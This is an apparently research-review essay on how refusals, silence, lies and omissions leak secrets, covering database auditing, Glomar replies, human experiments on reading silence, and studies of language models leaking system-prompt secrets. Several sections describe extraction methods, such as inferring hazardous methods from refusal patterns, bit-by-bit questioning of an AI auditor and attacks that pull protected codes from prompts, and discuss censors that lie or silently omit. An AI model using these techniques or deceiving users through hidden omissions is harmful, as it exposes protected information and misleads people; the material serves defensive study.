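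The user can get either the largest value or the sum, but not both, so it also matters which she asks for first. If she had started with the largest value, an auditor of unrestricted real numbers could have answered 9. It would then have had to refuse the sum, because a sum of 27 would have revealed that all three values were 9.

When data is bounded, an auditor may have to refuse even the first question. If every value is 0 or 1, a total of 2 for two patients reveals both their values, so an auditor that guards against every possible database can't give any totals. Shmatikov observes that this seems to be a reason to look at the actual values after all, which is what made the refusals leak information in the first place. Kenthapadi's thesis avoids this problem by relaxing the definition of a breach to depend on probabilities and allow for partial compromise.

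Lu, Vaidya and colleagues (2014) propose a different remedy in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat*. They work out everything each refusal leaked and treat it as known when the next question arrives. In the example with ranges, this would have stopped the auditor from giving the sum of 50. But it can't protect the three numbers that sum to 15, because a single refusal reveals all three.

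A rejection can also reveal the secret when the rule concerns probabilities. In slides titled *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies*, the secret is a person's age, and the system rejects a question if the answer would leave the questioner assigning more than 15% probability to the true age. If only one possible age would end up above 15%, a rejection reveals that it is the person's age. The system can again prevent this by applying the test to every possible age and rejecting the question if any of them fails.

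### Why random refusals are not enough

Refusing a few harmless questions at random helps at first, because a refusal then has more than one possible explanation. Suppose the auditor always refuses when the values are 5, 5 and 5, and otherwise refuses 10% of the time. If the user considers all 136 combinations equally likely, one refusal raises the probability of three 5s from 0.7% to about 7%, rather than to 100%.

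But she can ask again. If the auditor makes a fresh random choice each time, a second refusal raises the probability that all three values are 5 to 43%, and a third raises it to 88%, while a single answer would show that they are not all 5. Unlike the bank employee, she can multiply the ratios, because the random choices are independent. If the auditor instead stored its choice and repeated it whenever the same question came back, she could ask for the smallest value, which is also dangerous to reveal only if all three are 5, or for the difference between the largest and the smallest.

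If the auditor refuses every dangerous question and a share r of the harmless ones, each independent refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1/r. The ratio is 1 only when r is 1, and the auditor then refuses everything that a simulatable auditor would. The auditor could instead answer some of the dangerous questions, but then it would sometimes reveal the record.

### Refusing, lying or both

A database could also give a false answer instead of refusing. Research on controlled query evaluation, in which a program called a censor checks each answer before the user sees it, compares lying with refusing. *Controlled query evaluation for enforcing confidentiality in complete information systems* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2004) works through 12 cases, which combine two kinds of policy, users who do or don't know the policy, and censors that refuse, lie or do both.

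One kind of policy protects "potential secrets", which need hiding only if they are true. If a job applicant has cancer, the employer must not find out, but if she is healthy, the database may reveal that. The other kind protects "secrecies", where neither answer may be revealed. Biskup and Weibert's *Confidentiality Policies for Controlled Query Evaluation* gives the example of an applicant's sex, which an employer should not learn.

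A cautious designer assumes that the user knows the list of possible secrets and exactly how the censor works, and lacks only the data. Bonatti, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies*, compare this to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, by which a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. The attacker might be an insider who built the system. The protection must then satisfy indistinguishability, which means that for each secret there must be another possible database in which the secret is not true and which would have produced exactly the same replies.

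*Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) shows how to pass the test when a database may not contain the answer. Suppose an employer asks whether an applicant has cancer, and only a "yes" would be harmful.

| What the database holds | Refusing only the harmful answer | Refusing safely | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has cancer | refuses | refuses | "don't know" |
| She does not have cancer | "no" | "no" | "no" |
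| Nothing on the matter | "don't know" | refuses | "don't know" |

A censor that refuses only when the answer is a harmful "yes" reveals that answer by refusing. To keep the secret, it must also refuse when the database has no information on the question. Someone who gets a refusal can then conclude only that the answer is "yes" or that there is no information.

This protection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that out of 100 applicants, the database lists 5 as having cancer and 75 as not having it, with nothing on the other 20. The safe censor answers that the 75 don't have cancer and refuses to answer about the remaining 25, so a refusal raises the probability that an applicant is one of the 5 from 5% to 20%. An employer who rejects everyone the censor refuses to answer about will reject all 5. The test requires only that it remain possible, after a refusal, that the applicant doesn't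 have cancer. It doesn't require a refusal to be equally likely whether or not she is one of the 5 (a likelihood ratio of 1).

The lying column groups the applicants in the same way, so an employer who knows the method learns as much from "don't know" as he would from a refusal. Lying differs from refusing in that it leads an employer who doesn't know the method to believe a false statement.

A censor that lies also has to protect more. Suppose cancer and AIDS are both potential secrets, and the employer asks whether the applicant has one or the other. A truthful "yes" reveals neither secret. But if the censor later denies that she has cancer, the employer will conclude that she has AIDS, and if it denies both, he will notice the contradiction. A censor that can only lie must therefore lie in response to the first question, while one that can refuse may answer it truthfully and then decline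 to answer about each disease. If the employer already knew that she had one of the two diseases, there might be no safe lie, which Biskup and Weibert call a "hopeless situation" for lying.

Refusing can withhold answers that would have done no harm. In a database with complete information, a safe censor that relies on refusal has to refuse to say whether any applicant has cancer, even if the applicant is healthy, whereas a lying censor changes the answer only for those who are ill. A combined censor lies when a safe lie exists and refuses otherwise, and it can answer more questions truthfully than a censor restricted to one method.

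*For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) found that when the user doesn't know which facts are secret, refusal can give more useful answers than lying while protecting the same secrets. Such a user can infer less from a refusal, so the censor needs fewer extra refusals to keep the secrets from being inferred.

Refusal also has a practical advantage. Biskup and Weibert point out in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* that every answer a refusing system does give is reliable, which matters in a hospital where doctors and nurses use those answers to choose medication. But the user notices at once that the system is withholding something.

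The method of Bonatti and colleagues is designed to delay deception for as long as possible, a property called "longest honeymoon". When deception becomes necessary, the system leaves true items out of an answer but never adds false ones. A list of employees in some post, for example, might silently lack one name, and the user has no refusal to reason from.

### Hazardous knowledge

AI developers want to withhold some knowledge that could help people cause serious harm. Suppose someone wants to know which of eight methods would work for a dangerous purpose, and asks a model about them one at a time. The model explains why seven would fail and refuses to discuss the eighth. That refusal reveals which method works, even though the model followed the seemingly responsible rule of never describing the working method.

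This is an answer-dependent refusal, meaning that whether the model refuses depends on the true answer. A developer can produce this pattern unintentionally by training a model to correct users' mistakes and, separately, to withhold dangerous facts.

Corrections can also give the secret away. Seven corrections would identify the eighth method even if the questioner never asked about it, so refusing a few wrong suggestions as well would only slow him down. He could find the right method out of eight faster, in three questions, by asking yes-or-no questions about groups of methods. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes the general danger for an AI auditor that inspects private data on an outsider's behalf and may reply only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". An outsider who asks about a secret key one bit at a time gets the whole key in as many questions as it has bits. The paper proposes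 a strict limit on the number of questions as a defence.

A model that refuses every question about the choice of method, whether or not the questioner has guessed correctly, reveals only its policy. This is simulatable auditing applied to a topic, since the questioner could have predicted each refusal from the subject alone. But the topic has to be wide enough that refusing to discuss it doesn't identify the secret. If a model discusses 99 substances freely and refuses every question about the hundredth, it singles out that substance even though it treats all questions about it alike. The bank's assistant did much the same with the one client it wouldn't discuss.

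What a refusal reveals also depends on where the developer puts the filter. A filter that checks the model's draft can block it for containing the dangerous answer, so its refusals may depend on the truth. A filter that checks only the user's question can still leak the answer if people who knew which suggestions were right labelled those as dangerous in its training examples, because it may then have learned to block the right ones.

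Blocking harmless answers hurts people with good reasons to ask, such as a safety officer who wants to know whether a colleague's worrying belief is false. Performance measures can hide the dilemma. *Secret-Keeping in Question Answering* (2023) defines "information leakage" as the share of secret-bearing answers that a filter fails to catch, and "paranoia" as the share of harmless answers that it wrongly blocks. A filter that blocked only the secret-bearing answers would get a perfect score of zero on both, but its refusals would give away secrets just as the auditor gave away the three 5s. A filter has to block some harmless answers too if its refusals are to confirm nothing.

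### Neither confirm nor deny

Governments had to solve the same problem when people requested secret files. In 1974 the CIA used a ship called the *Hughes Glomar Explorer* to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The journalist Harriet Phillippi later asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. Lawyers now call this a Glomar reply.

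An ordinary refusal to release a file reveals that the file exists. The Glomar reply, which neither confirms nor denies that there is a file, hides this only if the agency also gives it when there is no file. Suppose people ask an intelligence agency about 1,000 named individuals, 10 of whom are its agents. If the agency gives the Glomar reply for all 1,000, the probability that any one of them is an agent stays at 1%. If it truthfully answers "no records" for the 990 others, the Glomar reply identifies all 10 agents. If it answers "no records" for only 90% of the 990, the Glomar reply covers the 10 agents and 99 other people, and the probability that any one of them is an agent rises to about 9%.

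So the agency must stay silent even when an honest denial would be easy and kind, as when someone's neighbours wrongly take him for a spy. Each exception would make its remaining silences more revealing. Witnesses who decline to testify face a similar difficulty, because listeners tend to suppose that a witness with nothing to hide would have answered. Shmatikov's slides quote Oliver North, on the Iran-Contra arms deal, and Enron's former auditor David Duncan, who both declined to answer on constitutional grounds.

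Biskup and Weibert give a more everyday example. Jim has sneaked out of doing the housework to watch his team play. He must hide from his wife both whether the team won and whether he knows the result. If she asks, "I'd rather not say" would give him away, because if he had stayed at home he would say that he didn't know. Refusing would protect Jim only if he always refused to discuss football results.

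An AI assistant may need to hide whether it has confidential instructions. If it replies "I can't discuss my instructions" when it has some, and "I have none" when it doesn't, the first reply confirms that they exist. To keep the secret, the developer has to make the assistant give the same reply in both cases.

### Where a model differs from a database

The theory assumes a precise list of what to protect. Researchers can write one for an experiment. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), for example, they planted made-up 16-character secrets in models and searched the replies for exact matches. No such list exists for hazardous knowledge, because the danger of a paragraph depends on what it adds to the text a reader already has, and a developer can't list all of that text.

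A censor also keeps a log of what the user has learned. Bonatti and colleagues treat several users as one, in case they share what they learn. A public AI service would have to pool the histories of millions of strangers to do the same, and it would still miss what they learned from books or other companies' models. A determined person could also get around a limit on questions by opening another account.

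A database auditor follows a fixed rule, whereas a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. A single refusal is therefore weaker evidence than in the examples above, but repeating the question can make up for that. Suppose a model refuses correct suggestions 60% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time. If someone submits the same suggestion 50 times and gets 30 refusals, that result is about 58 times as likely if the suggestion is correct as if it is wrong. But they would need to know the two refusal rates, which probably shift with the wording of the question, and they could estimate them only from suggestions they already knew to be correct or wrong.

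A model can also be wrong. The database in the example really did contain three 5s, but a model may refuse a useless suggestion because it sounds frightening and discuss a dull one that works. Its refusal confirms at most that the model or its filter associates the suggestion with danger. We need experiments, rather than the logic of the censor, to measure how closely refusals match the truth in practice.

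Lying would avoid some of these leaks, at least with users who don't suspect it. But it conflicts with developers' published honesty rules, and a censor can lie safely only if it remembers every lie and keeps later answers consistent. A model that talks to many people in separate conversations can't easily do that, and two users who compared its answers could find a contradiction.

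## Experiments on how people read silence, hedges and refusals

A refusal reveals a secret only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. Similarly, a shop that leaves out a dishwasher's poor rating hides it only from customers who don't wonder why it is missing. Most experiments on whether people draw such conclusions have used human speakers. Newer experiments with AI systems have mostly measured other things, such as user satisfaction.

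### A game of hidden numbers

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, the economists Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) turned the unravelling argument into a game. They brought 324 people, mostly undergraduates, to a computer laboratory at Harvard Business School and paired them anonymously for 45 rounds. In each round the computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and showed it to one of the pair, the sender. The sender could report the number or skip. Reports had to be true, and if the sender skipped, the message area on the receiver's screen stayed blank. The receiver then guessed the number, to the nearest half.

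Receivers earned 110 points for a correct guess, 90 if they were off by one, and less with each further step. Senders earned 110 points if the receiver guessed 5 and 90 if the receiver guessed 4, whatever the real number was. So senders wanted high guesses and receivers wanted accurate ones, and both sides knew it. If unravelling were complete, senders would report every number except perhaps a 1, and receivers would read a blank screen as a 1.

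Some people kept the same role throughout, while others switched at random. One group also got feedback after every round, including the real number and their own payoff.

| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 1s that senders hid | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Share of 2s | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Share of 3s | 18% | 22% | 15% |
| Share of 4s | 6% | 7% | 4% |
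| Share of 5s | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

A blank screen usually meant that the sender had a low number. In the fixed-role sessions, 1s and 2s made up 40% of the numbers drawn but 84% of the numbers hidden. Receivers lowered their guesses after a silence, but not by enough. A receiver who followed the unravelling argument exactly and guessed 1 after every silence would have guessed too low on average, because senders also hid some higher numbers.

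Because receivers were so trusting, it made sense for senders to hide a 2. Receivers guessed about 2 when a sender reported it, but 2.24 on average when the sender stayed silent. Senders seem to have understood this. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked them what receivers had guessed after a silence, and the fixed-role senders' average estimate was 2.27.

Receivers were worse at reading senders. In the same sessions, they thought senders had reported 27% of the 2s, when the real figure was 42%, and they underestimated the rate for 3s too. Anyone who believes that senders rarely report middling numbers will think one is fairly likely when the screen is blank. The receivers' guesses largely fitted their beliefs, so much of their error came from those beliefs. In terms of the likelihood ratio, they overestimated how often a sender with acceptable news would keep quiet.

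Some of the errors had nothing to do with silence. A few receivers guessed badly even when the number was on the screen, and in the fixed-role sessions, receivers guessed 4.7 on average when the sender reported a 5. Jin and colleagues used these mistakes to estimate how much confusion, or generosity towards the sender, might explain. When the hidden number was 1, they estimated that confusion and generosity would make guesses about 0.3 too high, but the actual guesses were about 1.1 too high.

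People also varied widely around these averages. Most were either close to fully sceptical or close to fully naive, where a fully naive person treats a hidden number as equally likely to be any of the five. In the journal version, Jin and colleagues (2021) describe "many" receivers as insufficiently sceptical.

Higher stakes didn't improve receivers' guesses. In an extra round that paid ten times the usual rate, they lost about 9% of what the best guess would have earned, compared with about 10% before. A separate group, playing with ten possible numbers instead of five, guessed 3.4 on average after a silence, while the hidden numbers averaged 2.6.

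Feedback did improve receivers' guesses. In the first 15 rounds with feedback, receivers guessed 2.19 after a silence, against a true average of 1.90. By the last 15 rounds, they guessed 1.50 and the true average was 1.46. In the fixed-role sessions without feedback, the gap between the guesses and the true average was 0.51 at the start and 0.59 at the end. After round 45, Jin and colleagues showed people in the changing-role sessions how often senders in their session had reported each number, but guesses over the next five rounds didn't significantly improve.

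Someone using an AI assistant seldom learns what a reply left out, so they are more like the players without feedback. Jin and colleagues make a similar point about restaurant kitchens, whose cleanliness diners can't easily check after a meal. They also cite evidence that film studios tend to keep weaker films from critics until release and that audiences don't fully allow for this.

### A silent minister and a silent colleague

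Receivers in the number game knew what the sender wanted, but outside the laboratory people have to judge a source's motives for themselves. In *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, Young, Madsen and Yousefi ran two studies to test whether people do this sensibly. In their model, a biased source who knows an unwelcome fact will lie if little depends on accuracy and keep quiet if lying is risky. A source who knows nothing may also keep quiet. Silence should therefore be the strongest evidence of an unwelcome fact when the source is well informed and under pressure to be accurate.

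In the first study, 325 British participants read eight short dialogues in which a politician ignores a question about a confidential report on the government's tax reforms. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament from outside the finance department. The question came either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or from a journalist in the street. The questioner asked either whether the reforms had improved the nation's wealth or whether they had worsened its debt.

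Participants took either kind of silence as a sign that the reforms had failed, and their beliefs shifted more when the politician was the minister or the question came in Parliament. A separate group of 49 people had estimated how biased, informed and constrained each politician would be. Using only those estimates, the model predicted 98% of the variation in the average answers across the eight dialogues. This is a close fit, but averaging the answers removes a lot of individual disagreement.

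The results of the second study, which the researchers ran first, fit their predictions less well. The 185 participants read about a man named Keith who says nothing when somebody asks whether his colleague Carl has committed an offence at work, such as embezzling money. If Keith was Carl's friend, his silence counted against Carl, and it counted more if the two worked together every day or if the question came at an official enquiry. If Keith was Carl's enemy, his silence helped Carl most when Keith rarely saw him and the question came at a company party. The researchers had predicted that it would help most when the two worked together every day and the question came at an official enquiry.

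The researchers suspect that participants allowed for loyalty, since even an enemy may not want to get a colleague into trouble, but they hadn't found a version of the model that reproduced the pattern. They had also lost nearly half of their planned observations to a software fault. Still, the second study is a useful warning about AI assistants, which often decline to answer for reasons unrelated to what is true. The researchers note that the model would need an extra term for a source with a genuine reason not to speak, such as an ongoing court case. A developer's ban on a topic is such a reason.

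Neither study could test whether participants were right, because the report and Carl were both fictional. The number game had a correct answer, and people who reasoned fairly consistently from their own assumptions still got it wrong. The two sets of results are compatible, because people may combine their assumptions about a silent source quite well even when those assumptions are poor.

### The missing compliment

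The politician and Keith said nothing at all, but an AI assistant that leaves something out usually writes several paragraphs about something else. This is more like a reference letter that praises the wrong things. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, treat such faint praise as an implicit argument from silence. They had already tested the idea in a conference paper, *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009).

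In that experiment, 95 students at Cardiff University read a fictional application to study mathematics from a boy named James, and rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place. They then read in a reference that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart", and rated him again. The ratings fell when this remark came from his A-level maths teacher, but didn't reliably change when it came from a tutor who saw him once a term. A third group read the same remark after the maths teacher's praise for James's ability with proofs, and their ratings rose.

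So the remark itself was not insulting. It harmed James when readers still expected to hear about his maths from someone who must have known how good he was at it.

The contrast between teacher and tutor was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test. The students' own estimates support the explanation better. Harris and colleagues asked them how likely the referee would be to leave out James's mathematical ability if he had it, and how likely if he didn't. Of the 62 students who had read only the faint praise, 58 thought the omission more likely if James lacked the ability, and none of the other four marked him down. The estimates also correlated moderately (0.43) with the students' individual ratings.

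### Satisfaction with AI refusals

Experiments with AI systems have focused on how people feel about being refused. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate 3,840 pairs of questions and chatbot replies. For each question, participants played someone with a particular motive. Someone asking for classic jokes, for instance, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to use against a particular group. The chatbot either answered in full, refused flatly, refused with a reason, steered towards a safer topic or gave what the researchers call partial compliance.

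People preferred full answers, whether they were playing a user with an innocent motive or a malicious one. Among the alternatives, partial compliance did best, cutting negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and contains no explicit refusal. Users may like it partly because they don't recognise it as a refusal.

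High satisfaction doesn't show that people understood what had happened. The ratings covered things like helpfulness, frustration and how open the model seemed. They didn't measure whether participants noticed that something was missing, or whether they attributed the vagueness to ignorance, caution or a rule.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) added false answers to the comparison. Their 599 American participants each read replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health and law. Each participant saw either zero, two or four refusals, and the other replies were split evenly between true and false answers. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones but were still more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal.

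When refusals were rare, explaining a refusal by saying that the system had found too little information, or conflicting information, raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When refusals were frequent, the gain was small and not statistically significant. Satisfaction did not differ between the two reasons. The researchers had assigned the reasons to the questions, so the reasons did not reflect what any model had found.

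Nahar and colleagues also tested whether people infer that a system that declines when unsure is more reliable when it does answer. Participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never did, and the researchers conclude that users don't automatically recognise caution as discernment. But half of the refusing systems' answers were false, the same proportion as in the group without refusals, so participants who trusted them more would have been mistaken. Whether people would notice a system that really did refuse selectively remains open.

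### Leaving out the doubtful parts

An assistant can also leave out the parts of an answer it isn't sure of. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 IBM employees AI-written biographies of little-known people in which, on average, 43% of the individual facts were wrong. The biographies came in five versions. One was unaltered, one highlighted the doubtful parts, and one highlighted the reliable parts. The fourth replaced the doubtful parts with "[..]", and the fifth made them vague, for example by changing a move to Paris in 1950 to a move to another country in the 1950s.

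Participants trusted the system more when it hid the doubtful parts. On a five-point scale, they rated its trustworthiness at 3.87 for both the version with gaps and the vague version, and between 3.22 and 3.31 for the other versions. They also judged statements about the person correctly 86% of the time with gaps and 90% with vague wording, but only 66% when the doubtful parts were highlighted.

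The trust was deserved, because human checkers had established which facts were false and the researchers removed or blurred only those. An ordinary assistant has to estimate which of its statements are doubtful, and will sometimes cut a true one or leave a false one in. Do and Geyer didn't test whether people would trust such an assistant less. Participants also didn't rate the text with gaps as significantly less complete than the original, although it had many visible gaps. With about 30 people per version, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the result gives little reason to hope that readers will object to unmarked omissions.

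### Reliance on hedged answers

Hedges keep the answer but change how much people rely on it. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those replies were wrong. For one group, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", while for another the hedges were impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but".

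People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. They seem to have done better because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge was no evidence that the answer it accompanied was wrong. The hedges worked as a general reminder to be careful, which is useful when half the answers are false. If only one answer in twenty had been false, random hedges would mostly have cast doubt on correct answers.

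Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". A model's choice between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" might easily be arbitrary, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites evidence that models' language about uncertainty doesn't reliably reflect the underlying information.

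Showing more detail about uncertainty can backfire. In the large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces) made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting its errors. This is possibly because readers took the unmarked words as safe, which would be an argument from silence. A single indication of uncertainty for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty about the relations between pieces of information led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves.

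### Inferences tested only with human speakers

Participants in Nahar and colleagues' study inferred that an AI system was less confident when it refused than when it answered. But the experiments on more suspicious inferences all used human speakers. They tested whether people conclude that a hidden number is low, that a minister's silence counts against the government, or that a missing compliment is a criticism. A computer played the sender in the high-stakes round of the number game, but it only repeated silences that people had chosen earlier.

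The experiments with AI systems measured satisfaction, trust, agreement and accuracy, so they provide little evidence about what participants thought a system was withholding, or why. Some users may see an assistant as like James's maths teacher, who must have known how good he was, and others as like the tutor who met him once a term. If the faint-praise effect carries over to AI, the first group will treat an omission as evidence against James and the second will ignore it. Finding out which group is larger would require an experiment in which an AI writes the reference.

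## Experiments in which models leak what they decline to say

Someone who gets a refusal from a deployed assistant seldom finds out what the assistant was withholding. Researchers can avoid this problem by putting a secret in a model's instructions themselves. They then know what the model is supposed to withhold and can check whether its replies reveal it.

Researchers say a model leaks when it reveals a secret, but also when it reveals only something about the secret. Suppose a bank tells its assistant to keep a client's missed March payment confidential. An outsider might learn that the client missed the payment, that the confidential matter has to do with payments, or only that the assistant is keeping something confidential. If the bank had instead altered the model so that it no longer produced anything about the client, an outsider might learn that somebody had removed something. The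 bank would mind some of these leaks far more than others.

### Refusals that quote the secret

In the crudest kind of leak, the refusal contains the secret. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) gave nine combinations of model and software a trade document, with instructions to protect certain values in it, such as the name of the company receiving the goods. A protected value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials with adversarial tasks. In 27 of those 52, the model quoted the value while declining the request.

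An evaluation that counted every refusal as a success would have missed just over half of these leaks. The 27 cases made up only 3% of the trials, so this doesn't mean that half of all refusals leak. Most of the leaks came from a few of the nine combinations, and three combinations never leaked. Lee and Lee warn against ranking the models by these figures, because the software around each model differed.

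In all these trials, the model had already received the protected value, and only an instruction told it not to reveal that value. Lee and Lee's remedy is a separate program that deletes protected fields before the model sees the document. In 105 test cases, protected values always reached the model when only an instruction protected them, and never when the program ran first. But the program did not remove the value in seven further cases where it was outside its labelled field, for example in a free-text remark.

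### Explanations that confirm a guess

A refusal can also confirm a secret without quoting it. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave 363 models a random code and told them to protect it and neither confirm nor deny guesses. Under sustained attack, 296 of the models disclosed the code at least once, so for most of them disclosure was a bigger problem than revealing refusals. In a small side experiment with three models, two sometimes refused when a text contained part of the code and never refused when it didn't.

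One of those two models sometimes wrote that the text overlapped with information it had to keep confidential, which revealed that a secret existed and that the text contained part of it. The other gave no reason, but its refusals still depended on the secret. Both models had instructions not to confirm guesses, but their refusals did so anyway, like an intelligence agency that refuses to confirm or deny only when asked about its real agents. The refusal rates are rough because each condition had only 20 trials, and the third model did not show this pattern.

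Explanations like this may have become more common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave no reason, and found that 72% of them were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. Users reasonably want reasons, but an explanation can reveal a secret through what it mentions, while a stock sentence can reveal one only through when it appears.

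Some systems return scores along with a decision, and those scores can also confirm a secret. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which a model scores sixteen possible mechanisms, one of them protected, plus the option of withholding the answer. A model can choose to withhold, as the rule requires, and still reveal the protected mechanism through its score. The test checks for this leak, which would be missed if only the chosen option were evaluated.

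### A secret word and a short story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) tested whether models leak a secret in writing unrelated to it. They gave a model a secret word, such as "lighthouse" or "patience", and asked it to write a short story without mentioning the word or hinting at it. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guesses would be right half the time.

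No story contained its secret word, but some came close to naming it. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening and polishes a great lens. For "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 described a stringed instrument and a bow.

| Writer | Correct picks, told not to reveal the word | Correct picks, told to avoid all associations | Exact word named within 20 guesses, told not to reveal it |
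|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% | 3% |

For a reader choosing between two stories, 79% accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3.8, slightly higher than the bank employee's ratio of 3. But the reader must already have the right word in mind. Naming the word without a candidate in mind was much harder (last column).

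These stories mainly leaked the topic of the secret, which is nearly the whole secret when the secret is a single common noun. By contrast, a story about money troubles might suggest that a bank's assistant had instructions about a client's debts, but it would hardly reveal which payment the client missed.

Holtzman and West then gave the models a stronger instruction, telling them to write about something completely unrelated to the secret and avoid any theme, image or word associated with it. Accuracy fell far below 50% for every model in the table except DeepSeek, because the models moved so far from the secret word that the other story, which had a different secret, looked like the better match. When Opus had to hide "patience", for example, it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. A reader who knew about the stronger instruction could reverse each choice, which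 would turn GPT-5.4's 9% into 91%.

A reader who doesn't know the instruction has more trouble inferring the secret word, because a story set by the sea makes "lighthouse" more likely if the model tends to write about things related to its secret and less likely if it avoids them. The stronger instruction also made open guessing much less successful. Across these five models and two others, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the guesser named the exact word in 45 of 210 attempts under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Telling the guesser to look for topics that a story conspicuously avoided raised its accuracy to 60% for Opus and 70% for Grok 4, but accuracy stayed below 50% for the other models tested this way.

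Sonnet hinted at one secret by leaving it out of a story. Under the stronger instruction, it wrote about lighthouse keepers in 10 or 11 of its 15 stories, for secrets as unrelated as "copper" and "entropy", but when the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Holtzman and West suggest that someone who read several of the stories could find the one hiding "lighthouse" by elimination. The reader would need some luck, because three or four other stories also lacked a lighthouse, so a missing lighthouse raises the probability that "lighthouse" is the secret from 7% to between 20% and 25%.

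Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak, but the evidence is weaker for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 42% and 45% under the ordinary instruction. They read these figures as a reversed signal. But when Opus and DeepSeek read GPT-5.4's stories, they picked correctly 43% and 50% of the time, so the stories may contain little signal. The 420 comparisons for each model also come from only 15 stories, each used in 56 comparisons. The significance tests treat the comparisons as independent, so one or two odd stories could affect the results more than the tests account for. This matters little for the results near 80%, which are far from chance.

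### Model size, jokes and decoys

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) showed no detectable leak, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, accuracy was 59% with 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% with 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West think that larger models keep better track of their instructions over a long text and can write a greater variety of stories. When two settings are about equally attractive, the secret may then determine which one the model chooses.

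Short jokes didn't reveal the word. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words and the same library joke for the other four. Long jokes of three or four paragraphs leaked the word for several models, with accuracy of about 70% for DeepSeek and Sonnet. Five-paragraph essays, which are almost as long as the stories but have a fixed structure, clearly leaked it only for Llama 4. So length matters less than how many free choices the writer has to make.

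The atoms joke may still have revealed that there was a secret. Without a secret word, Opus told the library joke all 15 times, so anyone who knew its habits would have found the atoms joke suspicious. But only the prompt without a secret told the model that it was a creative writer, and this difference may have been enough to change the joke.

Holtzman and West also tried telling the model to focus on a second word, a decoy, instead of the secret. Llama 4's stories then revealed the decoy 71% of the time and the secret 51% of the time, about chance. The decoy was less effective at hiding the secret with Opus and DeepSeek, and didn't help at all with Sonnet. In open guessing, the guesser found the secret in 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in 9, but never both. A reader who relied on the theme of such a story would sometimes be confident about the wrong word.

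An ordinary secrecy instruction helped most models keep the word secret. When Holtzman and West gave the word without asking for secrecy, accuracy was between 97% and 100% for four of the five models in the table. For Opus, it was 78% with or without the instruction. All the readers in these experiments were models, and the prompts were so short that the secret made up much of the text. Real instructions may run to thousands of words, and the influence of any single instruction on a story could be much harder to detect.

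### A number the model avoids

Avoidance is easier to measure when the secret is a number. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models that had random numbers in their instructions and were told to keep them secret. All eight refused direct requests for the numbers, with no leak in 160 attempts. The researchers then trained separate, smaller models to reconstruct the numbers from replies to ordinary requests.

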